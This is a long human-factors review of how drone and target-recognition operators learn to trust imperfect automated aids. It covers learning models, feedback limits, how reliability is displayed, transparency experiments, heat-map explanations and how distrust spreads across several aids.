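Nobody warned the students about the changes. On average, their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The aid's most recent answer had a large effect on their estimates. Students who had been through a period when the aid was unreliable still gave it lower estimates after it became reliable again.

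Students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than themselves. But after the aid had been unreliable for a while, how often they accepted its advice diverged from how reliable they thought it was. Operators' estimates of an aid's reliability may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will accept its advice after it has performed badly.

A simple learning rule explains much of this pattern:

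new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. The table shows the average estimate of two imaginary operators who both start at 90%.

| | *α* = 0.10 | *α* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| After a single error | 81% | 88% |
| 10 ships after reliability falls to 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 40 ships after reliability falls to 50% | 51% | 68% |

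The fast learner's estimate changes too much after a single error, while the slow learner's estimate of the aid's accuracy is still far too high after 40 ships. A mixture of the two fitted the students' estimates best. In this mixture, people use the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart.

However, individuals differed a lot. Among students whose estimates clearly fitted one model best, 7% to 47%, depending on the group, were best described by a model with no learning. Some of them may not have been trying, but a commander still can't assume that everyone who has spent a week with an aid has learned how good it is.

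### Why people underrate an aid

People often underestimate an imperfect aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that the aid's errors stand out because people expect automation to be flawless. Memory may contribute too. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, people used an aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures. Those who then learned how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who had to judge from memory.

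New users also tend to check too much, as in Schuler's drone experiment, where checking declined with practice.

Another cause is that people overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions. When the AI was confident, people changed their minds less than they should have, more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they doubted the AI. Operators who wrongly believe that they are 95% accurate therefore need to know their own score as well as the aid's, because telling them only that the aid is 90% accurate might have little effect.

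### Learning without feedback

An operator who marks a vehicle as hostile may learn days later what it was, or never. Without an answer, the operator can only compare the aid's judgment with their own. Suppose that both choose between "enemy" and "friendly", that their errors are independent, and that the operator is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*. They will agree with probability:

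*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

For an operator who is right 75% of the time, the results are:

| Aid's real accuracy | How often it agrees with the operator |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 75% |

An operator who is wrong a quarter of the time and treats every disagreement as the aid's mistake would think that a perfect aid was wrong a quarter of the time. The operator would also see only half the real difference in error rate between a good aid and a poor one. Both problems are worse for less skilled operators.

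An aid's misses are even harder to learn about, because an operator who also overlooks the target gets no sign that anything went wrong. If an aid marks 70 of 100 targets and the operator finds ten of the other 30, the operator knows of 80 targets and thinks the aid finds 87.5% of targets, when it finds 70%. This is one way trust can rise after an aid fails, as it did among the participants in *Near-Perfect Automation* who overlooked a failure.

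When targets are rare, operators learn little about an aid's misses from spot checks of unmarked objects. With a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, about one unmarked object in 892 is a target. An operator who inspected 100 of them would have an 11% chance of finding a miss. If the hit rate fell to 0.60, the chance would still be only about 36%. In both cases the operator would most likely find no misses and conclude that unmarked objects were safe to ignore.

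A control station could help by estimating how much the operator trusts the aid. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) tests a Bayesian model of changing trust on data from a surveillance task with four drones, whose threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. A station might use such a model to warn operators whose trust was too high. But participants in that task reported their trust after every trial, which would be a burden in real work, and a station with no way to check whether the aid was right lacks the same feedback as the operator.

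### Army operators who barely noticed the difference

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether operators would trust a good aid more than a poor one. Their 22 participants were qualified to operate the US Army's Shadow or Gray Eagle drones and had about six years' experience on average. Each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator, controlling the sensors of one Gray Eagle 3,000 metres above the ground. The main task was to find an important person in a crowded civilian area.

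Meanwhile, a target identification system reported the locations of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared. The system was 90% accurate with 10% false positives for half of the operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false positives for the other half.

Wilson and colleagues expected a large difference in trust (*d* = 1.0), like those in similar experiments. The difference they found was less than 0.2, and neither of two standard trust questionnaires showed a significant difference (p = .77 and .82). Operators with the better system did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. These results come from two single questions with one-tailed tests, so they are weak evidence compared with two full questionnaires.

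The experiment was too small to show that accuracy doesn't matter. The pandemic stopped recruitment at 22 people instead of the planned 34. With 11 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large difference that the researchers expected. The results are compatible with anything from a large difference in the direction they expected to a moderate one in the opposite direction.

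One hour may also have been too short for operators to learn the aid's error rate. If the system had reported ten vehicles, one group would have seen one false report and the other group three. Someone busy with another search could easily miss that difference, especially since it may be hard to tell from the drones' altitude whether a report is false.

Fatigue may have affected operators' trust in the two systems. Most operators arrived at about 6 p.m. after a duty day that had begun at 5:30 a.m. The gap in trust between the systems was largest among the most tired operators, at 5.0 points, compared with 0.4 among the least tired. This resembles the result of Wohleber et al., whose students came to rely less on the poorer aid over two hours. But dividing 22 people by two systems and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average.

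### Telling operators how accurate the aid is

If operators can't reliably learn an aid's accuracy for themselves, one remedy is to tell them. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews experiments that tested this. In the experiment most like a real control station, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four UAVs whose software identified targets as enemy or friendly. People who knew how often the software was right used it more sensibly and performed better.

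Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied combat identification, in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal and a friendly soldier's equipment replies. A reply always meant a friend. Without a reply, the device displayed "unknown", and the person ahead could be hostile, neutral or a friend whose equipment had failed to answer. Half of the participants learned how likely "unknown" was to be correct, and this improved their trust in the device and their use of it. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* also reports that, in Jamieson's later work, automatic target detection helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it.

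The way an aid's reliability is displayed also affects how well people use it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either within the main display or separately. Participants used the device more appropriately, and distinguished friend from foe better, with the mesh and with the integrated display. Soldiers may not check a probability if they have to look away from a target to read it.

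### Which figure to give

Du and colleagues compared three kinds of figure directly. Sixty students did a version of the tracking and threat-detection task that Schuler later used. Each student worked with a poorer detector and a better one, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout.

| | Overall reliability | PPV and NPV | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poorer detector** | | | |
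| Figures displayed | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Alerts accepted unchecked | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Silences accepted unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **Better detector** | | | |
| Figures displayed | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Alerts accepted unchecked | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Silences accepted unchecked | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

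Students who saw the predictive values relied on the aid's silence significantly more than the other two groups did, which left them more time for tracking. Those who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted alerts or in trust.

The pattern suggests that people read whatever figure they get as the chance that the aid is right. With the poorer detector, a silence was correct 92% of the time. This figure, the NPV, is the only one that operators can use to decide whether to check a silence. A student who read the correct-rejection rate of 69% this way would have thought that nearly a third of silences missed a threat. The overall figure of 74% would have misled students in the same direction, though less.

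Du and colleagues treat the NPV as the ideal rate of leaving silences unchecked, so with an NPV of 92% people should leave 92% of silences unchecked. As with alerts, though, the best strategy is to check either all silences or none, depending on whether a check gains more than it loses. On this measure, too, the students who saw predictive values did best if checks lost more than they gained, as they did in Schuler's version of the task.

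Telling people the aid's overall reliability produced about the same scores as telling them its predictive values, but threats were present on 30% of trials in this study. When targets are rare, most of a 90% reliable aid's marks can be wrong, and an operator who thought 90% of the marks were right would accept far too many. Du and colleagues also suggest testing counts instead of percentages, since people reason about counts more accurately. For example, "eight of the last 100 boxes were tanks" is harder to misread than "90% reliable".

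### Alerts that distinguish "possible" from "likely"

A single PPV covers every mark, from a clear silhouette to a vague shape. A graded alert gives the operator more information by using two thresholds. Take the aid with a d' of 2.56, and let it display "possible" for objects that exceed the threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate and "likely" for those that also exceed the one with a 1% rate:

| Base rate | PPV with one kind of alert | PPV of "possible" | PPV of "likely" |
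|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

At a base rate of 1%, the "likely" marks are 15% of all marks but contain two thirds of the targets the aid finds. An operator without time to check every mark should therefore start with the "likely" ones.

The table also shows that "likely" means near certainty on a crowded front line but only about one chance in three over empty country. A "possible" mark in empty country is wrong 97% of the time, so operators may learn to ignore such marks, and would then miss a third of the targets that the aid found. Designers should choose words or thresholds that suit the place where operators will use the aid.

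According to Du and colleagues, studies of alerts graded by certainty, including one by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), generally found that people trusted and depended on the more certain alerts more. Wiczorek and Manzey's results suggest that the grades mainly help with the operator's other tasks, because people can tell from them when to keep working on those tasks. Detection itself may not improve. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues, rings around sonar returns showed how likely each was to be a target, but people did not become better at telling targets from noise.

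The placement of cues may explain some of the mixed results. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) found that people seemed to use graded cues effectively only when the display combined them with the raw data. It recommends a plain yes-or-no cue when the cue and the data have to be separate. For tanks in a drone picture, this favours changing the box around the tank, such as using a dashed outline for "possible", over printing a probability in a side panel.

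### Practice with an aid that fails

Training can show operators failures that they might otherwise first see in combat. Hutchinson and colleagues did not test training, but their study included a temporary drop in the aid's reliability, which resembles it. The drop lowered students' estimates of the aid's reliability even after the aid had recovered. This effect is useful if operators would otherwise trust the aid too much. But if a training session includes far more failures than the aid will produce, operators may reject good advice for some time afterwards.

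Those students classified only 80 more ships, all in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last for weeks. The learning rule suggests that it would fade as correct answers accumulated. If an operator with a learning rate of 0.02 left training with an estimate that the aid was right 60% of the time, and the aid was then right 95% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 90% after 100 outcomes. If those numbers are realistic, operators would need regular refresher sessions, particularly with an aid that seldom fails.

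Trainers can avoid teaching the wrong error rate by separating what a failure looks like from how often it happens. In Du and colleagues' practice session, students encountered two hits, two misses, two false alarms and two correct rejections. The researchers told them that this detector was only an illustration and gave them the real figures afterwards. A trainer could do the same with pictures of farm trucks that the aid had wrongly marked as targets and snow-covered tanks that it had missed.

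### When accuracy depends on terrain or target type

An average error rate is least useful when errors cluster. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, made an aid's errors cluster in a simulated submarine periscope task. The aid gave 98 students the type and heading of each ship in 96 pictures. It was right half the time overall, but 100% of the time in clear air, 50% in haze and 0% in fog. It was also right 67% of the time at close range and 33% at long range.

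Together, these figures imply that in haze the aid was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones. A student could therefore have predicted every error from the visibility and the ship's distance in the picture.

Some students heard the aid's advice in a flat voice, and others heard it with a rising or falling tone chosen at random. For the rest, a falling tone marked certain advice and a rising tone marked uncertain advice. These students trusted the aid more, were better at judging when to use it, and were more confident in the advice they accepted. A humanlike face made no difference. The meaningful tones helped at the moment of decision, even though the picture already held enough information to predict the aid's errors.

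The tone was an ideal signal, because it rose exactly when the aid was wrong and showed whether the error was in the type or the heading. Real software can't signal its errors this perfectly. An algorithm trained on desert pictures may report high certainty when it misidentifies a tank in snow, so its designers should check its stated certainty separately for each kind of terrain before they display it.

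A general description of the conditions may not be enough. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people who monitored gauges that the automation caught "slightly under 100%" of faults in one context and "slightly above 50%" in another. They did not seem to do better than people in an earlier experiment who had no such information. However, the comparison is between separate experiments, and the figures were hit rates, the least useful kind of figure in Du and colleagues' study.

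This evidence favours giving operators counts for each kind of terrain and, where there are enough cases, each type of target. The figures in this example are invented:

| Terrain | Boxes later checked | Boxes that were enemy tanks | Known tanks without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 200 | 120 | 6 of 126 |
| Snow | 50 | 10 | 15 of 25 |
| Jungle | None | Not tested | Not tested |

Across the two tested terrains, 52% of boxes were correct. An operator who knew only that figure would expect more than half of the boxes over snow to contain tanks, when only one in five did, and would not know that most tanks in snow had no box. When the terrain changes, the station should display the row for the new terrain beside the image, since a busy operator is unlikely to look it up.

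The display should also show the number of cases. If six of 20 boxes over snow were correct, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 52%, so "6 of 20" is less misleading than "30%". Where nobody has tested the aid, the display should show that it is untested there, not an average from elsewhere.

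## What the aid should show about its reasoning

An operator who sees "6 of 20" beside a box over snow knows that the aid is often wrong there, but not whether it is wrong about this tank. Seeing the aid's reasons might help, because the operator could look for a mistake in them. Researchers call showing these reasons *transparency*. In most experiments with uncrewed vehicles, transparency led people to accept more good advice but rarely helped them reject bad advice.

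### Three levels of transparency

Most of these experiments use a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report. The model has three levels, which match three parts of situation awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Suppose an aid has marked a vehicle and recommends sending UAV 2 for a closer look:

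| Level | What the operator sees | Mock display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The aid's goal, current state and plan | "Goal: identify vehicle 14. Plan: send UAV 2." |
| 2. Reasons | The reasoning and the constraints behind the plan | "UAV 3 is closer (4 minutes against 7), but its route crosses an air-defence zone." |
| 3. Projected outcomes | The expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Arrival at 14:06 with fuel for 20 minutes. 70% chance of a clear view. Cloud forecast uncertain." |

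Now suppose the operator has just heard that the air defences are gone. With only the first level on the screen, the operator can't tell whether this news affects the plan. The second level shows that the plan was meant to avoid those defences, so the operator can see that UAV 3 is now the better choice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, similarly argues that operators may have information the aid lacks, and can correct its reasoning only if they can see it.

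Most of the experiments concern plans like this one rather than target recognition. A plan follows from a few facts that a display can list and an operator can compare with the map, but a judgment that a blurred shape is an enemy tank may not have reasons that can be listed and checked this way.

### The first multi-vehicle experiments

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students command a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. A software agent suggested plans and the students decided which to use. The students saw the first level alone, the first two levels, or all three, including uncertainty. With all three, they were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload.

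Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a base-defence task. They started with the first two levels, then added projected outcomes, and then added uncertainty separately. Performance was again best with all the information on the screen, and workload again did not rise, but this time people responded more slowly.

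The layout may explain the delay. Mercado and colleagues used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. Stowers and colleagues put most of the information below the map, as text and a sliding scale, which may have taken longer to read. Neither experiment compared the two layouts.

Showing uncertainty does not always add much. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Showing them projected outcomes improved their understanding of the robot and their trust in it, but showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

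### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

The largest body of evidence comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia that use the same task. For each mission, a student chooses between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Each factor has a stated importance, and conditions on the route, such as rain, change some of the scores. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle. When its advice is wrong, it has left out a relevant condition or miscalculated the effect of one.

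With low transparency, students see only how much weight the aid gave each factor. With high transparency, they also see bar graphs of its calculations, with a symbol for each condition and the amount it added or subtracted. If the aid leaves out a thunderstorm, its symbol is missing from the graph but still on the map.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students do 100 missions with each display, using a 75% reliable aid. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people, mostly students, with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. All 193 saw the aid's final scores, but only half saw how it had calculated them.

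| | Tatasciore and colleagues: low → high | Gegoff and colleagues: medium → high |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% → 91% | 88% → 94% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% → 73% | No significant difference |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s → 10.7 s | 18.0 s → 13.5 s |
| Workload rating | 4.5 → 4.2 out of 10 | 57.6 → 53.0 out of 100 |

Gegoff and colleagues used a strict test for accepting correct advice. Participants also had to recognise whether the information behind it was accurate.

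These rates imply that students in the 2024 experiment chose the right vehicle in about 82.5% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. They had been right in about 83% of practice missions without any aid, so the aid made them faster but apparently no more accurate when it didn't show its reasons. They would probably have improved at the unaided task with more practice, so even the high-transparency result is less impressive than it looks.

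The reasons contained much more information than the students used. Every wrong recommendation came with a visible error in the calculations, while only 10% of the correct ones did. Someone who compared the graphs with the map and rejected every recommendation that contained an error would have been right 92.5% of the time. The students accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations, and on average they used less than half of the 25 seconds available.

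Signal detection theory separates two changes in students' behaviour. High transparency made students better at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice. This alone should have raised acceptance of correct advice to roughly 89% and rejection of wrong advice to roughly 77%. But students also became more inclined to agree with the aid, which further raised acceptance of correct advice and cancelled most of the gain in rejection of wrong advice.

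Gegoff and colleagues found a similar difference when they varied the aid's reliability. People who saw only the final scores accepted correct advice less often from the 65% reliable aid than from the 90% reliable one. Those who also saw the calculations accepted it about equally often from both. Showing the calculations prevented the disuse that low reliability usually causes.

Showing the calculations did not prevent misuse of the better aid. People with the 90% aid rejected 65% of its wrong advice when they saw the calculations and 67% when they saw only the scores, so the calculations made almost no difference. People who saw the calculations from the 65% aid rejected 76% of its wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the better aid examined its reasons less closely. The evidence for this difference between the aids is weaker, because the 90% aid gave each person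 at most 12 wrong recommendations and the reported p of .02 appears to come from a one-tailed test.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments from the series. On average, high transparency led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. All six experiments used the same or a very similar task, so they are better evidence about that task than about others.

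### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can improve accuracy without helping operators recognise the aid's errors, by making them accept more of its advice. If the aid is right 75% of the time and the explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five percentage points, operators would accept 3.75 more correct recommendations and 1.25 more wrong ones in every 100. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

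The same change could be harmful when the advice is to strike. Suppose the aid boxes 100 objects, 90 of them targets, and the harms are those assumed earlier: 50 units for a missed target and 1,000 for hitting the wrong object. If operators accepted five percentage points more of all the advice, they would on average miss 4.5 fewer targets, avoiding 225 units of harm, but hit 0.5 more wrong objects, adding 500 units.

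An evaluator needs to measure how often people accept the aid's correct advice and, separately, how often they accept its wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told people before a simulated ship-navigation task which features of the situation the aid used. People then complied with the aid more and were better at avoiding collisions. With a mostly correct aid, people could get that result by understanding the aid better or simply by agreeing with it more.

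Some experiments found no benefit. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate and that people checked the aid's advice less. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another 2021 experiment, by Bhaskara and others, in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. That experiment can't be in the pooled analysis, because all four earlier experiments in the pool showed an improvement in this ability, so the pooled average may be too favourable.

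These results may occur partly because a detailed explanation looks like evidence of careful work. An operator who sees three neat graphs might assume somebody has already considered everything relevant. The operator can also end up reading the graphs instead of looking at the map, and the graphs repeat the aid's mistakes.

### When more detail makes things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied how much reasoning to display. According to the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while RoboLeader, the route-planning agent described earlier, recommended route changes. RoboLeader gave some participants no reason, others a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and others the same reason with the age of the report, such as "1 hour".

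When people knew little about the alternative route, the short reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without raising their workload. When the reason also gave the age of the report, people performed about as poorly as those who got no reasons, and reported more trust than those who got the short reason. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, because the fog may have lifted or thickened since.

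In a second experiment, people had information about both routes. Showing them reasons did not clearly help anyone, and it seemed to harm those who rated themselves as more prone to complacency. When reasons were on the screen, this group did worse than people who rated themselves as less prone.

The extra detail probably caused problems more because it was ambiguous than because it took up space. The bar graphs in the Western Australian task contained far more information, yet people decided faster with them. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the speed to using icons and graphs where other studies had used text. To show that an image is old, a designer could mark how far the vehicle might have moved since it was taken, so that the operator does not have to work this out from a displayed time.

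### Why confidence figures did not help

Half of the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, whether or not the aid also gave its reasons.

The students paid attention to the confidence labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer, accepted less of its correct advice (87% against 91%) and rejected more of its wrong advice (74% against 64%). The labels therefore changed which errors students caught, but not how many. Students with labels caught about 18 of every 25 wrong recommendations, the same as students without them.

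This may be partly because advice with a 60% chance of being right is still worth accepting, so the label can improve a choice between two vehicles only if it leads the student to check more effectively. These students had enough time to check every mission, so they gained little from knowing which ones were most doubtful. An operator without time to check every mark could gain more, as with graded alerts, but this experiment did not test that.

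A confidence figure also doesn't show what has gone wrong. A missing thunderstorm symbol points the student to the exact error, but a student who sees only "somewhat confident" has to search for it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots saw an aid's changing confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

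### Reasons take time to read

Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* used the same vehicle task and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency helped overall, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Another experiment in the series found that transparency also did not offset the harm that extra tasks did to people's use of the advice.

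These limits matter because an operator judging tanks may have only eight seconds left for a picture after answering a message. Even with the graphs, students in the 2024 experiment took nearly 11 seconds on average to make a correct decision about a vehicle, and they had no other tasks.

One possible remedy is to let operators choose when to see the aid's reasons. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was 80% reliable. Given the choice, students asked for high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a fifth of all the students never asked for it.

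In the first experiment, participants asked to see the aid's reasons more often on missions they had rated as difficult. But they asked about as often when a mistake would cost them a small part of their bonus (37% of missions) as when it would cost them a large part (40%). Choosing the display did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time, and in the first experiment it raised their workload ratings. Leaving the reasons on the screen therefore seems the better default, especially for strikes, since operators may not ask for them when the stakes are highest.

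In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system detected when students' trust seemed too high or too low and told them to take their time and check the display. These reminders did not improve the students' use of the aid either, although transparency again did.

Another option is for the aid to show its analysis without a recommendation and let people decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, expected extra information to help most without a recommendation. People seemed to examine the information more closely in that case, but the information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Close attention may not be enough if people can't combine the information into an answer.

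### What carries over to target recognition

Few experiments have tested transparency in target recognition, and their results conflict. In *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (Helldin, Ohlander and colleagues, 2014), people classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the sensors' accuracy and the result's uncertainty improved their classifications and trust, according to the 2018 review. But they took longer and reported a higher workload, unlike people in most of the vehicle-planning experiments.

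In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looked for hostile ships on a display that resembled a naval radar screen. An aid that directed their attention improved their performance, but transparency did not. The researchers suggest that transparency may be less useful when the situation keeps changing and people have to gather evidence over time. Watching a moving convoy from a drone is more like this task than like choosing between two vehicles with fixed scores.

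Transparency had advantages in the planning experiments that it may lack in a target recognition aid. The map contained everything needed to find the right answer, and the experimenters designed the display to represent the aid's calculations accurately. Students also learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. A drone operator may have a blurred picture of a tank, a classifier whose calculations cannot be accurately shown in three bar graphs, and no feedback for days.

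The tendency to agree more readily with an aid that displays reasons could easily carry over to drone operators, because it doesn't depend on whether the reasons can be checked. The improvement in judgment is less likely to carry over. It should be greatest where the reason for a mark is a fact the operator can verify, such as "no friendly vehicles reported within two kilometres". An operator who knows that a friendly patrol has just turned onto the road where the aid marked a tank can overrule the mark without identifying the tank from its shape.

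### Why a highlighted region may not reveal an error

The most obvious way to explain a judgment about a picture is to highlight the parts that influenced it. In one method, the software covers a small patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how much the score for "enemy tank" falls. It repeats this across the whole picture, then colours each patch by the size of the fall. In the resulting *heat map*, the brightest patches are the ones that lowered the score most when covered.

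A heat map can reveal some gross errors. If its brightest area is a patch of snow beside the vehicle, the classifier may be responding to the background. A developer who sees this in hundreds of pictures has good evidence that the software has this flaw.

An operator usually needs to know details such as whether a gun barrel is the right length for an enemy tank. A heat map that highlights the barrel shows where the relevant information was, but not whether the classifier got the length right. The map could highlight the same area on a friendly tank that the aid had mistaken for an enemy. It could also highlight the barrel because of a shadow or paint on it rather than its length.

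A highlight is useful evidence only if it looks different when the aid is wrong. Suppose that 80% of an aid's marks are correct, and that the heat map is brightest on the vehicle for 95% of correct marks and 90% of wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

| Brightest area | Chance that the mark is correct |
|---|---|
| Operator has not seen the heat map | 80% |
| On the vehicle | 81% |
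| Off the vehicle | 67% |

A bright area on the vehicle should hardly change the operator's mind, although it may look like strong confirmation. In the 2024 vehicle task, by contrast, the advice had a 75% chance of being correct overall, but a 23% chance when the graphs contained an error and a 100% chance when they contained none.

The map can also misrepresent what the classifier relies on. If the hull's shape and the barrel's length are each enough for a high score, covering one at a time will barely lower it, so the map will highlight neither. Covering a patch also creates an unnatural picture, and the classifier's response to that picture may not show much about how it handled the original. A heat map that appears only with a box gives the operator no help with targets the aid leaves unmarked.

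A comparison might be easier to check. The station could show the boxed tank beside pictures of the friendly and enemy types from the same angle, and draw the measured barrel length on all three. An operator who saw that the line ended at a tree branch would know that the measurement was wrong. The comparison would take longer to read than a coloured patch and would not help if the barrel was too blurred to see.

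The vehicle-planning experiments used text, scores and graphs, so we can't tell from them how operators would respond to either kind of picture. A direct test would show one group of operators the real heat maps, another group sham maps that always highlight the vehicle, and a third group only the boxes. If both kinds of map raised acceptance of correct and wrong marks by the same amount, the real maps would be making operators more likely to accept marks without helping them tell which were correct.

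## How errors in one aid affect trust in the others

Most experiments have found that when the aid on one drone makes errors, operators also lose trust in the aids on their other drones, though a small group of experienced fighter pilots showed no clear sign of this. For example, an operator supervising four drones who sees one aid mark a farm truck as a target may start to doubt all four aids. The operator may then spend time checking the reliable aids' marks and leave some of the faulty aid's marks unchecked.

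### Two hypotheses

An operator may judge each aid by its own record (*component-specific trust*) or judge all the aids as one unit (*system-wide trust*). Suppose the aid on UAV 1 is right 70% of the time and the aids on the other three UAVs are always right. An operator with component-specific trust would distrust only that aid, while one with system-wide trust would also lose trust in the other three. Researchers call this spread of distrust *contagion* or the *pull-down effect*.

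Operators may also fall somewhere in between. A simple way to express this is to let *w* be the weight that the operator gives to the group's average:

judged reliability = (1 − *w*) × the aid's own reliability + *w* × the average of all the aids

| *w* | Faulty aid | Each sound aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (component-specific) | 70% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 96% |
| 1 (system-wide) | 92.5% | 92.5% |

As *w* rises, the operator trusts the reliable aids too little and the faulty one too much. In target recognition, trusting the faulty aid too much can be the worse error, because the operator then accepts more of its false marks. Researchers have mostly worried about operators trusting the reliable aids too little.

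In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) count any effect of one aid's errors on trust in the others as system-wide trust. By that standard, an experiment can support the system-wide hypothesis even if its participants mostly judged each aid separately.

### When it makes sense to generalise

Whether one aid's error is evidence about the others depends on its cause:

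| Cause of the error | Marks to doubt |
|---|---|
| Dirty lens on UAV 1 | Those from UAV 1 |
| Faulty update installed on UAVs 1 and 2 | Those from UAVs 1 and 2 |
| Software that fails on snow | Those from any UAV over snow |
| New enemy decoys | Those from any UAV near the decoys |

If all four UAVs run the same software, an operator who sees one aid fail over snow should also doubt the others over snow, even if they have made no errors there.

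An operator who doesn't know the cause of one aid's errors can start by generalising to the other aids, then learn from each aid's results. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that UAV 2 shares the fault, which would make its aid 70% reliable, and otherwise expects that aid to be perfect. The operator should then expect it to be right 82% of the time. A 70% reliable aid would get ten marks in a row right only 2.8% of the time. After ten correct marks from UAV 2, the chance that it shares the fault therefore drops to about 4% and the aid's expected reliability rises to about 99%, so the operator should distrust it less than before.

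This correction works only if the operator finds out whether the marks were right and remembers which UAV they came from. Keeping one overall impression takes less attention than keeping four separate records, which may be why busy people do it.

In most of the experiments below that used separate aids, one aid was faulty and the others were perfect. Distrusting the perfect aids was always a mistake, but participants who didn't know how the aids worked could not be sure of that at the start. The results are therefore better evidence that people generalise distrust from one aid to others than that they are unreasonable to do so.

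### Experiments with gauges

Early work supported component-specific trust. Lopez and colleagues describe experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. They could control each subsystem by hand or let automation run it. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

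Later experiments, in which people monitored aircraft gauges, mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated UAV flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability.

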